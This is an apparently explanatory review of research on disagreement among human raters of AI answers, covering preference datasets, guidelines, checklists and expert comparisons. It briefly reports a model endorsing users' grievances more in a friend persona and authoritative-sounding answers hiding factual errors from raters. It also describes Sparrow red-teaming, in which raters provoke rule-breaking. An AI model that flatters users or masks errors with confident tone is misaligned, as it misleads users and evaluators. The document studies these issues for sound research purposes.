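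### Five causes

Disagreement is easiest to fix when it comes from an unclear standard. HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, includes the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer describes the server in the first person, as robust and scalable. The other displays a command prompt like a real server's and asks what to do next. Both interpret the request reasonably, so two careful raters can disagree about which is better, however much they know about databases. One more line in the instructions would settle it, such as "for role play, prefer an answer that acts the part over one that describes it".

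The wording of the instructions can also be vague. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same raters again won't reveal the problem.

Clearer wording helps much less when raters lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Another HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, meaning a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One answer proposes the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who never studied algebra can't see the mistake, and a criterion such as "the answer must be correct" doesn't help them see it. The criterion would have to state the missing fact, for example "the Sieve of Eratosthenes is the wrong algorithm here". Someone who knows algebra would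 have to write that, and it won't help with the next prompt.

A rater can also have all the necessary information and fail to use it. Summary B of the flea post wrongly states that nothing has worked, but a rater who skims the post may prefer it to an accurate summary because of its wording. A checklist item about which treatments worked would send the rater back to the post, so criteria can reduce inattention. But twenty such items might increase it, because a tired rater can tick boxes without reading.

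Some raters disagree because their values differ. A prompt in MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer lists some, and the other says that physical discipline is not acceptable. Two careful raters who know equally much about animals can still disagree about which answer is better. A rule can make them give the same label, but only because the rule's author has decided which values to favor.

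Finally, a rater may have no settled opinion. Suppose a user writes "Hello" and the two responses are "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and "Hello! What can I do for you?" Many people would choose one only because the form requires a choice, and might choose the other tomorrow. A rule favoring shorter greetings would make the labels consistent, but they would reflect the rule rather than anyone's preference. Allowing ties is probably better.

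A researcher could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Asking the same rater again a week later shows whether the label is stable. If it is, the researcher can supply the missing fact, then state the standard, and see which changes the label. A disagreement that remains after both steps is probably about values. Few preference datasets allow this test, because raters seldom see the same answer twice.

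### What raters disagree about in two large datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They obtained the individual labels, which the original releases had merged into one result per item.

MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs. Four raters from Prolific labelled each pair, choosing one answer or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. Zhang and colleagues count 189 raters, while Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, count 227 and describe them as having different levels of expertise. The raters also gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so researchers can test whether these can replace the overall preference.

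HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of answers, with three to five raters for each pair. Roughly 1,000 crowd workers in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other to get a preference.

Agreement between raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near-misses, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. No expert supplied a reference label for either figure. HelpSteer2's higher agreement doesn't show that scoring answers separately works better than choosing between them, because the prompts differed too. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection about harmful requests, and only MultiPref had disagreements over safety refusals.

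The team counted raters as diverging when they disagreed about the better answer and at least one of them had a significant preference. This happened on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. But raters significantly preferred opposite answers more often in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%). The public version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out about 2,000 pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who measures agreement on that version will overestimate it.

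Zhang and colleagues then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
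| More than one reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

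That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' reading of the answers, since they didn't ask the raters for reasons. Two long answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a reader can find a stylistic explanation for almost any split. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which leaves considerable room for interpretation. The scheme also has no category for raters without a settled opinion, and adding one would be hard because a single label doesn't show whether a preference is firm or passing.

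Instructions can resolve some disagreements even when they are matters of taste. In one MultiPref prompt, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. If the developer wants short answers to casual questions, one sentence in the guidelines settles this pair. Length is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets, and perhaps the easiest to remove. Removing it makes sense if raters are standing in for the designers, but not if the developer wants to learn what length people like.

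The figures for errors, 14% and 24%, probably underestimate how much missing knowledge matters, because an error that fools every rater causes no disagreement. If each of four raters independently has a 50% chance of preferring an answer with a wrong dose, all four will prefer it only 6% of the time, so the pair will usually show up as contested. If the error is so subtle that each rater has a 95% chance of preferring the flawed answer, all four will do so 81% of the time, and the pair will look like a clear case. A study of disagreement among crowd raters is therefore least likely to find the errors that most need an expert.

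Disagreement is still useful information, and ordinary training discards much of it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could tell pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. The standard models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Models that predicted a spread of ratings instead of a single number scored between 0.58 and 0.65.

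Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among MultiPref's raters to estimate how strong each preference was, and trained a reward model to separate the scores of two answers more widely when raters agreed more. This raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over standard training. When they instead used the raters' own marks of slight or clear preference, the gain was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant. When raters disagree about a pair because their values differ, it may therefore be better to keep the disagreement in the data than to write a rule to suppress it.

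### When trained and untrained people judge the same items

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), some of them at the Chinese AI company Baichuan, compared how two groups of annotators judged 209 preference pairs on general knowledge, logic, tables, mathematics and other subjects. One group was made up of highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of annotation training, and the other of external annotators from the general public. Each group marked the first answer as better than, the same as or worse than the second.

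Crowd raters and experts gave the same label on 70% of the pairs and opposite labels on 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group chose a tie and the other chose a winner. When the team compared only pairs with a winner, the groups agreed on 77% and gave opposite labels on 6.5%, so the remaining 16.5% must again involve a tie from one side. When both groups picked a winner, they therefore picked the same one about 92% of the time (77 out of every 83.5). Most of the disagreement was over whether either answer was better, which suggests that a clearer rule for ties could have removed a fair part of it.

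Yan and colleagues call the in-house group domain experts in their main text, but they describe its members' education and annotation training, not their expertise in each subject. The 70%, with a margin of error of about six points, therefore measures agreement between trained and untrained raters, and only loosely agreement with experts. The comparison also can't separate the effect of training from that of education, or show whether better instructions would have helped the external group.

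In a follow-up, the team had a system based mainly on GPT-4 label 85 of the pairs, deliberately favoring those on which the two human groups had disagreed. The system matched the in-house group on 64% and the external group on 44%. The 64% isn't comparable with the 70% agreement between the human groups, although the main text sets them side by side as if AI annotators were further from experts than human annotators were. The 70% covers all 209 pairs, and the external annotators must have matched the in-house group on far fewer than 70% of these 85, given how the team chose them. If anything, the AI system was closer to the experts than the external annotators were, though it may simply share some habits with educated staff.

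Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, compared novices with subject experts using single arguments rather than pairs. In earlier work, three experts in computational argumentation had rated 320 short arguments from an online debate forum as low, medium or high on 15 qualities, such as clarity and credibility. The researchers recruited 108 undergraduates with no experience in the field, each of whom rated ten of the 320 arguments.

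Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 among the novices, 0.40 among the experts and only 0.25 between the two groups. The novices agreed with one another about as well as the experts did, which suggests that each group had its own standard. If the novices had been making more random errors, they should also have agreed less with one another.

The novices worked from different definitions than the experts because the researchers simplified the experts' guidelines, which assumed training in the field. The experts counted a premise as acceptable if it was worthy of being believed, while the novices counted a reason as believable if it "could be true". That is arguably a lower bar, and the novices did give high ratings more often. The novices' agreement with one another is also somewhat inflated, because for 163 arguments with more than three sets of ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed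 best.

In the same study, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, rate the arguments with each set of definitions. Its ratings agreed more with the experts' when it used the experts' definitions, and more with the novices' when it used the simplified ones. It also gave more high ratings under the simplified definitions, as the students had. The model's knowledge was the same both times, so the wording must have caused the shift. The effect isn't universal, since ratings from PaLM 2, a Google model from the same year, tended to be closer to the experts' under either wording. Still, some of the gap between 0.25 and the figures within each group may come from the instructions rather than the students' lack of knowledge.

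### Raters who disagree with themselves

In the PRISM dataset, one rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 cases the content gave no basis for a preference. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. Only four cases looked like misreadings, including one in which the AI had repeated the user's prompt and received a 47 and a 1.

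Stated criteria can't help much with the greeting, but they should help with the role-model answer, because raters who have a rule about neutrality on public figures know which consideration counts.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain these results, because the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and handled clear items consistently, and it varied with the wording and the type of content. This rules out random clicking but is weaker evidence against ordinary lapses, since someone can pass an attention check and still skim the next item. The scale is also wide, so a rater whose scores vary by 30 points might still pick the same winner every time in a direct comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

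In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. On prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their errors did not cancel out. This is why removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

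No expert judged the prompts, so the figure shows how much the majority verdict depends on who stays in the pool, but not whether the original or the flipped verdict is right. Screening raters in advance also looks difficult, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. A developer would have to repeat some items and see which raters contradict themselves.

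### Keeping the question and improving the instructions

The simplest remedy is to change the guidelines, examples or training while keeping the rater's question the same. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) did this when they built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for models that judge answers about images. Three annotators marked each of two answers as correct or incorrect and then said which was better. In pilot rounds, some annotators flagged doubtful details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. Others presumably ignored such details. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and to count major omissions as errors too. For example, an answer that said only "this is a photo of a person" would now be marked incorrect if the task was to write a detailed caption.

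After the revisions, all three annotators agreed on correctness 75% of the time, up from 61%. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so average agreement between two annotators rose from 74% to about 83%. When annotators judged which answer was better, the rate of what the researchers call "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%.

These are large gains for a few paragraphs of guidance, but the annotators were experts Surge AI had recruited at $250 an hour. They could already recognize errors and needed to know which ones counted. A crowd rater told to look for "clear factual errors" still has to know the facts. In the same project, the researchers collected answers to questions in college subjects and mathematics, all with the correct final result, and the experts rejected about 40% of them because of flaws in the reasoning. A rater who could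 only check the final result would have accepted them all.

The new instructions also changed what annotators were asked to report. Annotators who ignore doubtful or minor points will agree more, partly because they no longer report everything they notice. That is fine for a benchmark that needs clean labels, but for medical advice, a developer may want an expert to flag doubtful details.

*Automating Annotation Guideline Improvements using LLMs* (Bibal, Gerlek and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger rise in Fleiss' kappa, from 0.593 to 0.84. The task was to find names in 20 short, messy texts such as tweets and sort them into categories such as person, location and product. GPT-4o rewrote the guidelines over four rounds. The original defined locations as "Names that are locations", and an early revision changed this to specific geographic locations or landmarks. Eight staff members, not crowd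 workers, then labelled the texts under both the original and revised guidelines.

The rise in kappa from 0.593 to 0.84 covers only 11 of the 39 names in the texts. Across all 39, kappa barely changed, from 0.488 to 0.499. Bibal and colleagues reached the higher figures by removing names that had caused disagreement for reasons the guidelines couldn't fix.

| Names included | Number | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
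|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.488 | 0.499 |
| Without names that were unclear in context | 25 | 0.558 | 0.613 |
| Without names that an annotator didn't know | 26 | 0.441 | 0.474 |
| Without names affected by inattention | 34 | 0.463 | 0.478 |
| Without any of these problems | 11 | 0.593 | 0.84 |

The table is more useful as a breakdown of causes than as evidence for the new guidelines. Twenty-eight of the 39 names (72%) had at least one problem that clearer guidelines would not solve. For example, one tweet joked about whether a football manager could "manage Real", and an annotator who hadn't heard of Real Madrid took Real for a person, a mistake that no definition of "person" would prevent. These problems arose even though the annotators were staff members who had been told to follow the guidelines closely.

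The test favors the revised guidelines in several ways, even on the last 11 names. The researchers decided which names to remove after seeing the labels and interviewing the annotators. They had also given GPT-4o the sentences that annotators would label and asked it to prevent new disagreements on them, so the result may not carry over to other texts. The reported confidence interval, 0.836 to 0.845, looks far too narrow for 11 names.

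Bibal and colleagues asked crowd workers to help improve the guidelines at an earlier stage. Only two proposed a change, one each, so the researchers had to imagine what the others might have suggested. Some workers tried to collect payment without doing the task. For the final test, the researchers used staff because they needed people who would reliably follow the guidelines. Better instructions may therefore help crowd raters less than they help the people researchers test them on.

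Researchers have tried to get better work from crowd workers since at least 2010. In some methods, workers point out ambiguous instructions, propose fixes and vote on them. In others, they justify their labels, read one another's reasons and reconsider. In their trials, Bibal and colleagues found that the chance to reconsider was critical for human annotators, especially when one member of the group knew the subject and could convince the rest. Discussion can supply missing knowledge that a general guideline can't, provided that the most persuasive person is right. Bibal and colleagues also saw people defend earlier choices that were hard to justify instead of admitting a mistake.

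### What training achieved with students, crowd workers and experts

In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, annotators read sentences from German restaurant reviews and recorded which aspects, such as food or service, each sentence praised or criticized. In a harder version, they also marked the words that named the aspect. Students and crowd workers learned the task from written guidelines and a short video. The two experts who built the reference set discussed their disagreements after each batch and refined the guidelines as they went.

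The study measures agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when one annotator adds labels another lacks. On the harder task, the experts' agreement rose from 63 in the first batch to 77 in the fifth. Average agreement was 72 for the experts, 51 for the students and 32 for the crowd workers. Feedback and discussion may have helped the experts improve, but the experts also gained practice with each batch, and some batches may have been easier.

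On the simpler task, the crowd workers scored 79 and the students 63, largely because two students had misread the guidelines. When a review didn't mention the price, they marked its opinion of the price as neutral instead of leaving the box empty. The researchers added a warning to the crowd workers' screen to prevent the same mistake. One sentence can fix this kind of error because leaving a box empty takes no expertise. Marking the right words was harder to teach. Crowd workers often selected overly long phrases or fragments, despite the guidelines and the video.

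The study then trained models on each group's labels and tested them against the experts' reference set. For the simpler task, the source of the labels hardly mattered. One fine-tuned model scored 85.6 with crowd labels and 86.4 with expert labels. For the harder task, the same model scored 65.5 with crowd labels, 69.3 with student labels and 71.5 with expert labels. It scored 66.2 with labels from a language model, although repeated runs of that language model had agreed with one another at 90, far more than the members of any human group had. Agreement was therefore a poor predictor of which labels would be most useful.

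### When everyone makes the same mistake

Apart from the comparisons between groups, nearly all of this evidence is about agreement within a group, and people who make the same mistake also agree with each other. The two students who misread the guidelines lowered agreement only because the people working with them had read them correctly.

Instructions can introduce shared mistakes as well as remove them. For example, three crowd raters might each pick the medically better answer 75% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them would then agree on 62.5% of pairs, and their majority vote would be right on about 84%. Suppose they then all follow a sensible-sounding new guideline to prefer the answer that gives an exact dose, which is the better answer on only 70% of these pairs. Their agreement would rise to 100%, but the accuracy of their majority vote would drop to 70%, because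 voting can't correct errors that all the raters share.

The Multimodal RewardBench revision is unlikely to have gone wrong in this way, because its annotators knew their subjects and were told to look for objective errors. The risk is greater with crowd raters, who know less and so are less likely to notice when a rule is failing. A developer can check for this cheaply by having experts who didn't write the guidelines label a few hundred pairs, then comparing crowd labels with theirs before and after each revision. None of the guideline revisions described here included that check with crowd raters. The closest evidence is still the DEXA experiment, which tested expert-labelled examples. Those examples helped, perhaps because they convey some of the experts' knowledge.

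## Separate questions about qualities, rules and yes-or-no items

A rater who records only one overall choice has to weigh every quality at once, however clear the guidelines are. Adding a separate question about accuracy means the rater has to assess it, even if they already prefer an answer for its friendly tone. Raters can then report a wrong dose that they noticed but considered less important than tone, while those who never noticed it still have nothing to report. Whether separate questions bring crowd raters closer to experts therefore depends on why the two groups disagreed.

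The separate questions can cover broad qualities such as accuracy, specific rules such as "do not offer financial advice", or yes-or-no items written for the task.

### Accuracy, helpfulness and language

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in answers and checked who noticed them. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 questions that need no special knowledge. Some answers were correct, some contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones, and some imitated an advanced or an intermediate learner of English. Each of these six kinds had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. One answer with major errors, on how to deal with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

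On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers made 5,280 pairwise comparisons of these versions. For each comparison, they saw a question with two answers side by side and chose the better answer or called a tie. They could not submit for the first 20 seconds. Twenty "experts" judged 200 of the same comparisons with the same instructions. They qualified by holding at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were well-educated readers rather than specialists in the subjects. In a second version of the task, raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately.

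Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Every kind of answer starts at about 1000 and gains points by winning comparisons. If two kinds of answer have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A against B, counting a tie as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means an expected score of 64%.

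| Answer | Crowd, overall | Crowd, accuracy | Experts, overall | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1056 | 1162 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 963 | 1029 | 1096 | 1158 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1036 | 1024 | 1206 | 993 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 955 | 832 | 710 | 746 |

When asked only about accuracy, crowd workers rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955. This eight-point lead gives the correct answer an expected score of 51%, close to chance. The lead was 33 points in the workers' overall choices, so asking about accuracy did not widen it. The experts' overall choices, made before they were asked about accuracy separately, put the same two kinds of answer 197 points apart, an expected score of 76%.

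Asking about accuracy separately did help GPT-4. In its overall choices, it rated 100-word answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. On accuracy alone, the flawed answers scored 993 and the short correct ones 1158. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found that it sometimes preferred a flawed answer even after detecting the errors, apparently because the instructions also asked about the level of detail. A separate accuracy question removes detail from the comparison, which helps a judge that has found the errors but given them too little weight, whereas the crowd workers seem not to have found them.

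Lack of knowledge can't be the whole reason, since people don't need training to doubt ten cups of coffee a day. Lack of attention probably explains more. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, while a crowd worker could finish one in little more than the required 20 seconds. *Style Over Substance* compares crowd workers from 2023 with better-educated and perhaps more careful people, so it can't show how crowd raters would compare with a veterinarian or a lawyer. The expert figures are also rough. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the 200 comparisons, so a difference of a few dozen points could be due to chance.

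Cohen's kappa between crowd workers and experts was 0.08, barely above chance. It covers only overall choices and includes ties, which the experts used more often. For the three separate qualities, the comparison uses Elo ratings, which can be similar even when two groups disagree about individual pairs. Still, on this evidence, asking about accuracy separately gives no reason to ignore the advice in one of the paper's headings, "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!"

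### Comfort, another perspective, or agreement

Crowd raters did better in a study with more carefully defined questions. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-5.6 answers people who post on Reddit to vent or ask for advice. With a clinical psychologist, they defined nine behaviors and grouped them as Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. If a user writes that their sister skipped their birthday out of selfishness, "that must have hurt" soothes, "could something have come up?" reframes, and "she clearly doesn't care about you" endorses the user's explanation.

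For each behavior, raters marked whether it was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. The experts were two annotators from a university's professional counseling program. The crowd raters were 94 American adults from Prolific, who used a version of the form adapted for lay people. Both groups judged the same 60 answers, with about three crowd raters per answer.

| Group of behaviors | Expert with expert | Crowd rater with crowd rater | Crowd average with expert average | Present: crowd found it | Absent: crowd left it unmarked |
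|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 60% | 86% |

The first and third columns of figures are quadratic weighted kappas, and the second is an intraclass correlation, which measures how closely one rater's scores track another's. The last two columns use the crowd's majority vote and include only cases where both experts agreed. Individual crowd raters agreed poorly, but their averages matched the experts' averages moderately well.

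Chi and colleagues describe endorsement as a blind spot because the crowd found only 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked. But the average of the two detection rates, shown in the last column, is about 73% for each of the three groups of behaviors, so the crowd could tell presence from absence about equally well in each. They said yes more readily for some behaviors than for others. They saw comfort in many answers where the experts saw none, and they wanted stronger evidence before calling something endorsement. Worked examples of borderline cases might correct this more easily than they could supply missing knowledge. With only 30 instances, though, the true detection rate for endorsement could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

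The separate questions showed a difference that the overall ratings didn't. GPT-5.6 endorsed the user's side more when told to answer as a friend than as a therapist, but the crowd rated both styles as about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). The crowd wasn't necessarily wrong, since agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be the right response. A developer who wants to know how often a model takes the user's side has to ask raters about it directly.

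The study had no crowd raters working without the definitions, so it can't show that the definitions brought anyone closer to the experts. Two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did. Their kappas with the experts' average were 0.63 to 0.72 on the three groups of behaviors, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for the crowd's average.

### Seven questions about the same pair

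*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* tests on a larger scale whether crowd raters agree more on separate qualities than on an overall choice. Its CrowdRAG-25 dataset contains judgments from 420 Prolific workers on 1,352 pairs of answers to search queries. Five workers compared each pair and answered seven questions about it. The table gives the workers' agreement on each question, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

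| Which response … | All workers | Without the weakest workers |
|---|---|---|
| better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| has a more consistent writing style? | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| looks at more aspects of the topic? | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| explains things more in detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| is clearer about how different views fit together? | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 |

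Only the two questions about coverage had clearly higher agreement than the overall choice, and a rater can nearly answer those by counting. Workers agreed less on writing style and on how views fit together than on the overall choice. In *Safe RLHF*, by contrast, crowdworkers agreed more on helpfulness and on safety than on one overall preference. The comparison isn't quite fair to the separate questions, because workers could answer "neutral" on these but not on the overall choice, and some neutral answers will have differed from other workers' choices. Still, these results don't suggest that narrower questions are automatically easier to agree on.

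Removing roughly the weakest quarter of the workers helped far more, raising average alpha from 0.19 to 0.41. The researchers identified those workers with a statistical model that estimates competence from the pattern of everyone's answers. The model tends to give low scores to workers who often disagree with the others, so removing them raises agreement almost automatically, and it could also exclude the one worker who knows the subject.

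None of the seven questions covers factual correctness, which the researchers left out because checking it requires comparing each answer with its sources in detail. That was sensible for a crowdsourcing study, but it omits the quality on which experts have the clearest advantage. The 30-pair expert check doesn't make up for this, because the three researchers who did it judged only pairs that the crowd had found hard to settle, and they agreed with one another hardly better than chance (an average alpha of 0.03).

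### One rule at a time

A question such as "is this answer harmful?" leaves each rater to decide what counts as harm. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind tried replacing it with specific rules. They trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". They drew on earlier lists of online harms, consulted a lawyer about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice, and kept each rule short enough to make sense alone.

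A rater saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it in conversation, and then recorded whether it had. In a separate task, raters compared possible replies and chose the best one.

Some of these rules require less expertise because they change what the rater has to recognize. Judging whether investment advice is sound takes financial knowledge, but noticing that a chatbot has given investment advice takes much less. Raters still face borderline cases, because the rule allows general questions about investment and they have to decide where general information ends. Such a rule also works only when the developer wants the chatbot to avoid a subject. A medical chatbot that is supposed to give doses needs raters who can tell whether the doses are right.

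Glaese and colleagues compared the specific rules with one general rule, which told the chatbot not to make statements that could be considered harmful. They collected 1,078 conversations with an early version of the chatbot. Raters tried to make it break a specific rule in about half of the conversations and the general rule in the rest, where their instructions listed the specific rules as examples. New raters then judged every conversation against all the harm rules, including the general one, with two raters for each rule.

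To compare the specific rules with the general rule, the researchers merged the answers on the specific rules into one verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for that verdict and 0.37 for the general rule on the same conversations. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46, don't overlap.

Both figures measure agreement among raters, and the test had no expert reference. Merging answers may also have raised agreement for the specific rules. Each rater judged at most five rules per conversation, so a verdict that merges more than five rules combines several people's answers. This can make the verdict more consistent even if no single answer is more reliable. The researchers also dropped "unsure" ratings, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

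The first half of the experiment bears more directly on the choice between instructions and separate questions. Raters assigned the rule on financial advice often got the chatbot to break it, while raters assigned the general rule seldom thought of trying, even though their list included financial advice. Raters are evidently less likely to act on a criterion they only read in the instructions than on one they are assigned. These raters were provoking bad answers rather than judging them, but a rater who compares two answers with a long guideline open in another window may similarly forget parts of it.

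In at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule, raters found harms that none of the specific rules mentioned, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. A rater with only the specific rules would have had nowhere to record these harms, so it makes sense to keep a general question at the end of the list.

### Yes-or-no items

For a checklist item, raters judge whether an answer does something, not how well it does it. Two raters who both see that an answer mentions side effects may still disagree about whether its coverage deserves a 3 or a 4, and a yes-or-no item removes that disagreement.

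The survey by Chen and colleagues describes two projects in which yes-or-no items raised agreement among human raters. In TICK (2024), a model turns each instruction into its own yes-or-no checklist, and human evaluators who received these checklists agreed with one another substantially more. Mallinar and colleagues (2026) broke broad rating scales into precise yes-or-no criteria and kept only those most relevant to each query, which significantly improved inter-rater agreement. As the survey reports them, neither finding concerns agreement between crowd raters and experts. Some of the improvement may come from having fewer possible labels.

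Judges who check an answer item by item can also easily miss what the whole answer leaves out. Chen and colleagues cite Zhang (2026), which found that on tasks where completeness matters, AI judges with a detailed rubric did better when they gave one overall verdict than when they checked each item separately. Human raters may have the same problem, though the finding concerns models.

The largest body of evidence on yes-or-no items comes from physicians who worked on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. They wrote 48,562 criteria. For a smaller set of 34, called consensus criteria, several physicians each read a conversation and a model's answer, then marked a single criterion as met or not met. These criteria included whether the model had asked for missing context or referred emergencies to a doctor.

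*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the verdicts were "met", physicians would often agree by chance, so agreement of about 78% across all the criteria corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.37. HealthBench's own analysis reports lower agreement between physicians, at 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives the rarer "not met" verdict as much weight as "met".

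So even physicians disagree in more than a fifth of cases when they apply physicians' criteria one at a time with only two possible answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also found substantial but uneven agreement when two groups of physicians, one mostly junior and the other mostly senior, applied yes-or-no rubric items to the same answers.

In HealthBench, the wording of the criteria seems to have little effect on how much physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which criterion a physician was applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that called for a value judgment. However, the 34 criteria are unlikely to include many bad ones, and the wording would probably have explained more if physicians had applied careless first drafts.

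Missing information mattered more. When the conversation left out relevant context or contained an ambiguous phrase, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty about the medicine itself didn't change the odds. For example, if a parent asks about a child's fever without giving the child's age, two physicians may assume different ages and judge the answer accordingly. A criterion could tell them which age to assume, but only if someone foresaw the gap. Even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

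None of the HealthBench raters were lay people, so the data provide a ceiling for crowd raters but can't show how close a checklist would bring them to it.

### One impression behind every answer

All of these methods depend on raters judging each question separately. A rater may instead form one impression of the answer and repeat it in every box. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) presents a way to expose this halo effect.

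Prolific workers checked answers for ten kinds of error, marking yes or no for each. Some prompts were shown with an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. An answer about gin under a question about bicycles is irrelevant, but its facts may still be right, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers rightly marked the misplaced answers as irrelevant. They also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, but didn't mark them down for repetition or formatting. Perhaps this halo effect is strongest where a question is hard to check and raters fall back on their general impression.

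An answer's tone can create the same kind of impression. Hosking and colleagues told models to write some answers cautiously and others with authority, then compared the error rates from the crowd's labels with those from their own careful labels. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

| Tone the model was told to use | Factual errors, according to the crowd | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
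|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowd found fewer. Workers had a separate question about facts and instructions to look them up on Wikipedia or Google, but they still missed most of the errors. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers labeled only about 60 answers in each style and weren't subject specialists, but the crowd found errors in authoritative answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

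Better-educated raters also let one quality affect their scores for another. In *Style Over Substance*, the 100-word and 50-word correct answers were equally free of errors, but the experts rated the longer ones 140 points higher on accuracy, and the crowd rated them 93 points higher. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered the crowd's accuracy score more than adding several minor errors did. On language, the experts gave fluent answers with major factual errors a score of 1010, compared with 1109 for correct ones.

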